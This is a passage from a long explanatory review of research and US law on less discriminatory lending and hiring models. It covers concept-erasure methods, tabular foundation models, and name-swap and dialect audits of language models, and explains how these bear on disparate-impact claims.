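Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. That is the minimum for fitting seven constants, and they used far more in their experiment. They generated 10,000 synthetic records of 20 numbers each and trained models with 100 different penalty weights, three times at each weight. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The fitted curves followed the observed frontiers closely, even though group membership depended on the inputs and their proof covers only the case where it doesn't.

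This is a promising start, but the experiment involved no real applicants, text or video, and no model as large as one a plaintiff would contest. The researchers call the method conservative because their theorem gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss, so the true frontier should be at least as good as the estimate. But the bound depends on having the right constants, and they found that many different sets fit the same points. They suggest that a claimant might choose a curve entirely below the observed points. The defendant's expert would surely object, because such a curve makes the contested model look further from the frontier.

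The method doesn't require anyone to name or inspect features, so it suits models whose features are learned. Foundation models complicate it because the formula has one N and one D, whereas a lender may have pretrained the model's backbone on billions of transactions and trained its head on a few hundred thousand loans. Cen and colleagues don't say which numbers to use in that case.

It is also uncertain whether a court would accept an estimate instead of a model. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" an alternative, which is hard to do if nobody has built one. The researchers suggest that an estimate could at least support a request for the developer's model and data.

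### Comparing different kinds of model

Lenders can also begin with a comparison that takes less work. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a vertical search, which adjusts one kind of model, from a horizontal search, which compares several kinds. They trained five standard types on 2021 mortgage applications and plotted the expected value of the loans each would make against the share of Black applicants it would deny. They call the framework relational because the lender chooses a balance between the two. The random forest without race as an input produced the highest loan value but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, denied the fewest when race was an input.

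The plot is easy to read, but the researchers had no record of defaults, so they assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. An "accurate" model here is therefore one that imitates past lenders, including any discrimination by them. The idea still seems useful for learned features, since a lender could attach the same simple head to several backbones and compare the results before paying to adjust one.

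### Is it legal to use race or sex in the search?

All these methods need data on group membership, but they use it at different stages. Laufer and colleagues' search uses it only to compare finished models. The methods of Gillis and colleagues and of Cen and colleagues use it while setting the model's weights. Some of Samad and colleagues' models take race as an input when they score an applicant. This carries the greatest legal risk because two applicants who differ only in race could get different decisions.

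Black and colleagues argue that comparing finished models is clearly lawful, because the chosen model applies one formula to everybody and never receives anyone's race. In *Ricci*, the candidates had already taken the promotion exam, and some had spent a lot of time and money preparing for it. The Supreme Court also noted in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that compares models on past borrowers, before scoring anyone new, is in a similar position. Black and colleagues also argue that *Students for Fair Admissions* is different, because the universities there used race to decide on individual applicants and the Court decided the case under the Constitution, which doesn't bind private companies.

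King and Wang reach a similar conclusion from the employers' side. They would let a developer constrain how the algorithm learns from its training data, but not constrain the selections it then makes. They also think the analysis could supply the "strong basis in evidence" that *Ricci* requires. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) describes adjusting training data and model design as a proper response to disparate-impact law and entirely different from affirmative action.

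The opposing argument is that choosing a model for its racial results is still a choice based on race, even if the model never receives anyone's race. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability lends some support to this argument. In the example of ten applicants, switching from a model in the first row to one in the last can mean that one man loses his loan and one woman gains one. The man could say he lost it because of his sex. Black and colleagues would answer that nobody is entitled to a particular model when several perform equally well.

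That answer is persuasive when the models perform equally. It is weaker when the lender gives up accuracy to reduce the disparity, because the man can then say that the lender passed over a better model. Black and colleagues also want regulators to accept a modest loss of accuracy when it would greatly reduce a severe disparity, and a lender that follows this advice weakens its defense. The law is also less settled on using group data to set the weights than on using it to compare finished models, and Black and colleagues concede that the legal status of some newer techniques is unclear.

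The text of Title VII still requires employers to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In credit, Regulation B now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies," according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Venable notes that lenders are still liable under the rule for disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait. A lender subject only to this rule therefore has little legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model, and could still face a claim over how it used group data in the search. Mortgage lenders have more reason to search because borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

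## Can a pretrained representation be made less discriminatory?

A lender that buys a pretrained backbone can still change the model, though not the millions of transaction histories the backbone was trained on. It can choose a different backbone, take the representation from a different layer, fine-tune the network on its own loans, or erase information about a protected trait before the representation reaches the head. It can also train a different head, reword the prompt if the backbone is a language model, or move the cutoff. Each change produces another model that might be a less discriminatory alternative.

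The lender's options depend on what the vendor, meaning the company that supplies the backbone, hands over. Some vendors release a model's weights, so the deployer (the lender or employer that makes decisions with the model) can run the whole network itself. Others accept records and return representations, or return only a finished answer. The table shows who controls each choice:

| Choice | Vendor releases the weights | Vendor returns representations | Vendor returns answers |
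|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Deployer | Deployer, by changing vendor | Deployer, by changing vendor |
| Layer | Deployer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Fine-tuning | Deployer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Erasure | Deployer, at any layer | Either | Vendor |
| Head | Deployer | Deployer | Vendor |
| Prompt (language models) | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Cutoff | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if the answer includes a score |

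An employer that sends résumés to a commercial language model is usually in the last column, although some vendors offer fine-tuning as a service. The vendor controls the whole network but typically doesn't know who the applicants are, which of them later repaid a loan or did the job well, or what other tasks its customers plan to use the model for.

### Training a network to hide the trait

Researchers proposed a similar division of labor before foundation models existed. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, imagined an impartial party that would convert people's records into a representation without information about group membership. Companies could then train their own classifiers on it. The method describes each person by their degree of resemblance to a set of prototypes, which are artificial typical people. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three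 quantities:

loss = a × difference between the groups' average resemblances + b × information lost about each person + c × prediction error

If the first quantity reaches zero, any weighted sum of the resemblances has the same average in both groups. Sharma's feature adjuster is meant to do something similar for a single named input.

Later methods use an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the protected trait from the representation. The main network is trained to do its own task well and to make the adversary fail. At each step, it receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, which pushes its weights in a direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) recommended this method for representations that third parties would use for unknown purposes.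 Many foundation model vendors now supply such representations.

That year, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a failing adversary was poor evidence of success. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which was chance. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets:

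| Task and trait | Probe's accuracy after ordinary training | Probe's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the new probes were still 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the adversaries. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all of the information. The new probes probably did better because an adversary has to keep relearning a representation that changes at every step, while a new probe trains on a finished one. An auditor should therefore ask a vendor for the results of new probes rather than the adversary's final score.

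### Erasing a direction

Adversarial training changes how the network learns, so it doesn't help a lender whose backbone is already finished. Linear erasure changes only the output. The standard method is least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, express in one formula:

erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the numbers in the representation to have equal variance and no correlation with one another. P keeps only the part of the rescaled numbers that correlates with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original representation gives both groups the same average on every number. With two groups, this removes a single direction from a representation of 512 numbers. The developer needs to know people's groups to calculate W and P, but not to apply the formula to new applicants.

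LEACE changes the representation less than any other linear edit that equalizes the group averages. Suppose the groups differ on the first of two correlated numbers but not on the second. LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, rather than with zero, so a head trained on the original numbers still receives similar input.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict the trait better than a constant guess, which ignores the representation, if and only if the group averages are equal. "Better" means a lower loss, where the loss is any convex penalty for mistakes, such as the one logistic regression minimizes. Equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose that, after erasure, one of the numbers in the representation is 0 for everyone in group A, but +1 for half of group B and −1 for the other half. Both groups average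 0, so erasure has succeeded, but a head that approves everyone above 0.5 will approve half of group B and nobody in group A, giving an adverse impact ratio of zero.

Suppose a trait has been linearly erased from a representation, leaving a number x that is 0 for everyone in group A and either 1 or −1, equally often, for people in group B. A nonlinear head could identify everyone's group by squaring x. A linear model that chooses among three outcomes could also separate the groups. If it scores approval as x, refusal as −x and referral to a loan officer as a constant 0.5, and picks the highest score, it will refer everyone in group A and nobody in group B. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves more generally that the predictions of such multiclass models can reveal an erased trait completely.

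Real representations also retain a lot of nonlinear information. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrities' faces from four image models, erasing one labeled attribute at a time. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. On the data they used to calculate the erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees that score, so a vendor's test on the same data doesn't show how well the erasure works for new applicants.

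Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. A vendor that managed it could make a strong promise to its customers. Any approval decision is also a guess at group membership, if one guesses that approved applicants belong to the group with the higher approval rate. The balanced accuracy of this guess is ½ + ½ × the gap in approval rates, and therefore

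gap in approval rates ≤ 2 × best possible balanced accuracy − 1

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) bounds the disparity of any decision based on a representation by how well the trait can be predicted from that representation. If no classifier could predict the trait with more than 55% balanced accuracy, no head could produce a gap above 10 percentage points. But a probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, so an auditor can't certify the limit by training a few probes that fail to predict the trait.

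### What equal selection rates cost

Even perfect erasure would have a price. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would succeed in a job, and an employer selects the same share, s, of each group:

first group's error rate ≥ |0.30 − s|

second group's error rate ≥ |0.10 − s|

sum of the two error rates ≥ |0.30 − 0.10| = 0.20

The first two lines hold because an employer that selects more or fewer people than would succeed must make at least as many mistakes as the difference. The third holds because the distances from s to 0.30 and from s to 0.10 always add up to at least 0.20. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, for any representation and head, the sum of the groups' error rates must be at least the difference in their base rates (their true success rates). In this example, at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or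 more.

The employer may hardly notice the errors if one group is small. If the group with the 10% success rate makes up a tenth of applicants, the employer could select 30% of each group and have an overall error rate of only 2%, with every mistake in the smaller group. If the employer aims for the four-fifths benchmark instead of equal rates, it could select 30% and 24%, which reduces the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates from 20 percentage points to 14.

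An inaccurate model may reach equal selection rates without making any more errors, since error rates of 15% and 12% add up to more than the 20-point difference in base rates. The base rates come from recorded outcomes, so if supervisors rate one group unfairly, part of that difference is measurement error, and the calculation overstates how much error equal selection would require.

Equalizing the groups' averages can also create a disparity between people with the same outcome. Suppose 60% of group A and 80% of group B repay their loans, and erasure gives both groups the same average score. If repayers still outscore defaulters by the same average amount in each group, repayers in group B must score lower on average than repayers in group A. He et al. proved that when base rates differ, a representation that still predicts the outcome linearly can't have equal group averages both overall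 and among people with the same outcome.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extended the result beyond averages. If base rates differ, features with the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome, carry no information about the outcome at all. For a yes-or-no decision, they also calculated how much disparity a useful model must accept:

selection gap + error gap ≥ base-rate gap × (share of good applicants approved − share of bad applicants approved)

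The selection gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates. The error gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates for good applicants or for bad applicants, whichever is larger. Say a lender approves 70% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones in both groups, and the groups' repayment rates are 60% and 80%. The right side is the 0.20 difference in repayment rates times the 0.50 difference in approval rates between good and bad applicants, or 10 percentage points. The error gap is zero, so the selection gap has to be 10 points. The groups' approval rates are 50% and 60%. The adverse impact ratio is 0.83, so this lender would meet the four-fifths benchmark without equalizing approval rates.

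Smola and Smola tested three ways of training fair representations, including adversarial training and the 2013 prototype method, on two income datasets and one of criminal defendants. Most of the resulting models were well below the bound, meaning they lost more predictive power than necessary. A rule that applied randomly drawn cutoffs to ordinary scores, with the cutoffs chosen separately for each group, reached the bound over part of its range. But American employers can't use this rule because Title VII forbids different cutoffs by race or sex, and a lender that used it would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

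He and colleagues propose erasing the trait only among people with the same outcome. Their medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the information to hide:

| Prediction (AUC) | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
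| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly damaged the linear model but not the neural network, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form. The new method repaired most of the damage and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. This case favored the new method because the tube and the diagnosis were strongly related. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. For the celebrity faces, where the attributes were mostly weakly related, the new method's average benefit was small.

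A lender using this method would need to know both the race of past borrowers and whether those borrowers repaid. A vendor rarely has this data and would need a different erasure for each task, so the deployer would probably have to do the work. The method would also preserve any difference in scores that unequal repayment rates explain, so a plaintiff could still prove a disparity. But the lender could better answer the charge that its model penalizes one group's good borrowers.

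### Telling a model not to discriminate, and editing it

An employer that receives only answers from a language model can instruct it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked. Karvonen and Marks tested four of them, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, on real résumés from information technology workers. They changed only the cues to race and gender. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points.

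Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, raised the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small, from 2 percentage points to 11, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and they answered yes or no. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For some combinations of model, context and instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

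These gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of itself mentions people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity, but gaps of similar size remained. In *AgentFairBench*, a later test with artificial profiles, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in hiring, and names typical of white men again scored lowest. Favoring Black candidates or women doesn't excuse an employer, because Title VII protects applicants of every race and both sexes.

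Karvonen and Marks brought the gaps in the realistic settings close to zero, which the instructions had failed to do, by making midpoint edits to the open models' internal representations for every token at every layer. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.5 percentage points for Gemma-2 and 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model, but by much more for the smaller Gemma-3 model.

The edits carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés and from names to college affiliations. They also worked whether the prompt used Meta's details or General Motors' details and a strict hiring limit. One plausible reason is that a model represents race in much the same way whatever else is in the prompt, while the rest of the text can weaken the effect of an instruction.

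This evidence all comes from one team and covers one kind of decision. The prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The tests covered only two races and two genders, so they can't show whether similar edits would work for age or disability. Morla and colleagues covered hiring, lending and medical triage, but they varied the prompts and did not edit the models internally.

The edits also require access to the network's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use them only on the open models. An employer that uses a commercial model would need the vendor to apply them. An edit that makes a model ignore names won't equalize selection rates between groups of real applicants whose education or experience differs, so the employer would still have to measure its adverse impact ratio.

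### Foundation models for tables

Some foundation models accept tables of named variables. A lender can give such a model a table of past borrowers, including who defaulted, and a table of new applicants. The model then estimates each applicant's probability of default without further training. Its developers pretrained it on a huge number of artificial tables, so that it learned to find patterns in new tables.

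In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, with the largest gains when data were scarce or defaults were rare. The researchers suggest that broad pretraining might also make lending fairer by reducing reliance on biased local history, but their experiments concern accuracy and don't test that idea.

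Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested the fairness of an earlier TabPFN model and fine-tuned versions of it. The models were more accurate than the alternatives, but their improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent. These improvements were particularly unreliable when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as might happen if applicants with low incomes tended to leave the income box empty.

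Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, built fairness into the pretraining. They generated artificial datasets in which a protected trait influenced other variables and the outcome, then regenerated the outcome without that influence. The model learned to predict the regenerated outcome from the biased data. After training on about 1.5 million such examples, which took roughly three days on one graphics card, it could process a new table without anyone specifying which variables cause which. They report that it removed the trait's effects well in both constructed and real-world scenarios.

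FairPFN would be hard to use for American lending or hiring. It assumes that the protected trait has two values and that no hidden factor influences both the trait and the outcome. It also needs the trait as an input for every new applicant, which carries a high risk of disparate treatment. It is designed to remove the trait's total effect, including any effect through education or experience that an employer might be able to justify as business necessity. If sex affects income and income affects repayment, the model estimates who would repay if sex did not affect income, but the lender needs to know who will actually repay.

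Ordinary tabular foundation models are easier to audit than a backbone for raw transactions because their columns are still specified features that a reviewer can read through. Drop-one analysis should take little compute, since the lender can delete a column and rerun the model without retraining it. The lender can also change which past borrowers it includes in the input and compare the resulting disparities.

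### Does a frozen backbone leave fewer alternatives?

A lender that freezes its backbone and tries a thousand heads searches a smaller set of models than one that can also retrain the backbone. The larger set includes every model in the smaller one, since retraining could in principle leave the backbone unchanged. How much the lender loses by freezing the backbone depends mainly on the heads it considers. If the backbone gives every applicant a different representation, a sufficiently flexible head could reproduce any pattern of approvals, but it would have to memorize individual applicants. A linear head on a 512-number representation can adjust only 512 weights and a cutoff.

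A head can use only the information that the backbone passes to it. NuFormer's network takes about 145 transactions as input, so an older record of steady rent payments may not reach the head. If those payments would have identified good borrowers in a group with little credit history, the lender can't reduce that part of the disparity by training more heads. It would have to change the backbone or add rent payments as a specified feature.

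An experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests that the head alone can still greatly affect discrimination after gender is erased from a representation. They used a language model's representations of short biographies to predict people's professions, then compared the shares of women and men in each profession whom the model identified correctly. Before erasure, the typical gap between these shares was 0.198, and accuracy was 79.3%. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084 and accuracy to 77.3%. When they refitted the head to the erased representations, accuracy rose only to 78.1%, but the gap nearly doubled, to 0.158.

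Both heads used the same frozen representation, so a lender in a similar position could have chosen either. This model multiplicity makes a search worthwhile. The experiment also shows a risk in buying a representation with a trait already erased. Training a head for maximum accuracy can restore much of the disparity, even when the head is linear.

There is less evidence about how much retraining the backbone would add. PRAGMA's small gain from fine-tuning was in accuracy, and no public study seems to have searched both frozen and fine-tuned models for the lowest disparity at the same accuracy. A bank could run this test on its own loans by training many heads on the frozen backbone, repeating the search with fine-tuning and with other backbones, and comparing the best result from each on held-out applicants.

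The comparison would have to be repeated for each use of the backbone, because fairness among people with the same outcome depends on what the outcome is. Smola and Smola cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no features that allow accurate predictions can be fair for every task. A vendor that tests a backbone for credit scoring therefore can't promise the same result for fraud detection or marketing. The vendor could offer customers both the original representation and a version with the trait erased, so that a lender could test heads on each.

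## What have audits of language-model decisions found?

An employer that sees only a commercial language model's answers can't probe the representation behind them, but it can change an application and see whether the answer changes. In a name-swap test, an auditor submits applications that differ only in a name or another cue to group membership. If the answers differ consistently, the cue must be the reason.

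Economists devised the test for human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and reported in 2004 that résumés with names typical of white Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a version of the test with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Within the same employer and occupation, applications with white names still had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

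The test is much easier to run on a model than on a human recruiter, who may notice getting the same résumé twice. A model can evaluate it thousands of times in separate requests, with no memory of the earlier ones.

### Hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the test on fourteen models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

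GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, output "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. Of the thirteen later models, four had no significant gap and nine favored Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favored women, by as much as 5.80 points.

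Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. That fits OpenAI's models, but the claim that older models favored white candidates rests on a single old model. Another 2023 audit found that Claude 2.0 favored women and minorities, according to the review of earlier audits in Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026).

The average gap also doesn't show how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The gap implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favored the Black name and about 1,460 favored the white one. Some of these differences may have little to do with race, since any change of name might tip a borderline case. An auditor could test this by swapping one white name for another.

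**Salaries.** A model that picks women for callbacks more often than men may still assign them lower salaries. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. The study tested each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 1% to 2.8%. An earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues, which Lukk describes, found that two models preferred women's names when choosing among candidates but assigned women lower salaries when judging candidates individually.

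The salary gap in the newer study comes partly from differences in wording. The men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic." In one case, the woman was a "people manager" and the man a "technical lead," jobs that an employer might pay differently regardless of who held them. On 300 résumés with identical descriptions for men and women, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where Keita and colleagues could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

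**Context and format.** Results also depend on what else is in the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks's experiments with company details showed. Lukk tested whether the format of the question also matters, using requests for charitable aid. Fourteen models rated some requests one at a time and ranked others side by side. They scored Black claimants slightly higher than white ones when rating, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower than white ones when ranking.

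Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. When the claimants' stories differed as well, so that the prompt looked less like a test, the gap was $121.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale. This gap is about half the advantage Lukk had found and could be due to chance.

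The order in which candidates were listed mattered about as much as their race. In rankings of four people, the one listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. If an auditor always listed the white candidate first, this advantage could look like racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one résumé under different names. The models ranked the copies equal every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. These comparisons were useless for detecting discrimination, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, rotating the names so that each group had the strong résumés equally often.

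An audit can give misleading results if the résumés aren't balanced across groups. In one study, rewording the prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but the researchers then noticed that the two groups had received different résumés. When they compared the same résumés, the effect was 0.01 points.

The null result comes from a study of only twelve résumés and forty names, which could reliably detect an artificial bias only if the bias was fairly large. It is still good evidence that recent models respond little to names when given a short prompt and a plain résumé, but weaker evidence that this holds for the longer prompts that employers write.

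### Lending

The first well-known mortgage experiment found a much larger gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, combining three credit scores with two races, Black and white. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

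When the researchers added an instruction to "use no bias," the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell to 0.14 points. But the main experiment stated each applicant's race, which no lender should do. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities in other models of that period, and when only a name or a city hinted at race.

Later results depend heavily on which cue to race is changed. Tripathy and Buckmann changed only applicants' names and found no racial gap in Gemma-3's mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead changed the neighborhood in 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They ran each application through four small open models twice, once with the area's real figures for relative income and minority population, and once with the figures for a nearby,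 mostly white area with a similar income.

Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, for Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications with a white area's figures. The same model favored Black names most strongly in the fourteen-model hiring audit, but in the mortgage test it treated applications from Black areas worse in all five states studied. An employer or lender therefore can't assume that a model will favor the same group in another task or with another cue.

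These gaps may overstate what a borrower would face. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a reviewer reading a list of inputs would have removed. The prompt also left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The experiment is better evidence that small models respond to a racial statistic than that they would infer race from an ordinary address.

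**Reasons for denial.** Mistral-7B, the fourth model, denied both versions of the applications at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic areas in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the white-area versions of the same applications. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often in minority areas, though the prompt contained no credit history. An audit of approval rates would miss both problems. Applicants can't fix or dispute "Other," and Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial.

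Instructions helped less here than in the 2024 experiment. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama adapted for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Telling Qwen to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised its gap to 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues put these instructions in a format that three of the four models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions' effect. A lender would have to test its instruction on the model it uses, since the same wording narrowed the gap in one model and widened it in another.

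### Dialect

Deleting an applicant's name and address does not remove their writing style. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits and suggested less prestigious jobs for their writers. When asked directly about African Americans, the same kind of model described them positively. According to Lukk's account, training on human feedback seemed to widen the difference between the attitudes in these direct answers and the hidden ones in the responses to dialect.

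*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show more dialect bias when they see two versions of a text together. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version that crowdworkers had written to express the same intent. Three models scored both versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, first separately and then together.

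Even when the models saw each version separately, they tended to give the standard version higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most of these differences grew when the models saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger. Naming the dialects in the prompt often increased the bias further, which is surprising if developers have trained their models mainly to avoid open prejudice.

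A model can easily treat two résumés alike when only the names differ. Two versions of a tweet are harder to treat alike because they differ throughout, and the model has to determine whether those differences matter. This may explain why the tweet results seem to conflict with the name tests, where models ranked matching applications equal.

The models scored traits from tweets rather than choosing people from job applications, so the size of the effect may differ in hiring. The study still gives employers a reason to test cover letters and interview transcripts separately from names, especially if their software compares candidates directly. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias for some traits but increased it for others, and worked less reliably in direct comparisons.

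### Agents that can ask for more information

An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. A lending agent might ask one applicant for an extra pay stub and approve another immediately. Even if both get the loan, the first had to do more, and some people asked for more documents will give up. A test that records only final decisions would miss this.

AgentFairBench, which Morla and colleagues built, includes a measure of such unequal requests. It gives a model the same profile under six names, covering Black, white and Hispanic men and women. The model has to decide directly, reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or decide whether to request one more piece of information. For the last of these, the measure is

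information-request disparity = highest group's request rate − lowest group's request rate

In the hiring test, Anthropic's Haiku requested more information in 10 of 60 decisions about Black women and in 5 of 60 about each of the groups with the lowest rate. This difference of 8.3 percentage points is of a size that often arises by chance among six groups of 60 decisions. The researchers found no significant disparity in requests in any of the three domains.

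AgentFairBench obtains each decision from a single request to a model. If the model outputs a request for information, the benchmark doesn't supply any, so it doesn't test a working agent and can't detect bias in the records an agent would retrieve or in how the agent would use them. Morla and colleagues found no general tendency for disparities to grow as they made the task more agent-like, but they say their test was too small to rule one out.

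Their work exposed a statistical mistake that other auditors could easily make. An early draft compared the spread in scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are naturally farther apart than two random numbers are. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ,

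expected spread of six ÷ expected difference between two = 2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

So almost the entire result would have appeared even without any bias. With the right comparison, four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and task showed a significant effect of group. All four effects were small, and all were in hiring.

### What a name swap proves in court

A name-swap test compares two versions of one applicant, while a disparate-impact claim compares the selection rates of real groups. The results can differ in either direction. Suppose three hiring models each select 60% of the comparison group:

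| | Effect of the protected group's names on its selection rate | Protected group selected | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | None | 40% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 3 points lower | 57% | 0.95 |
| Model C | 3 points higher | 43% | 0.72 |

Model A passes the name-swap test perfectly but falls well short of the four-fifths benchmark, perhaps because it gives higher scores for a credential that fewer members of the protected group have. Model B meets the benchmark but penalizes people for their names. Model C favors the protected group's names but selects members of that group at a much lower rate than other people. Many recent models in the fourteen-model audit also favored the protected group's names.

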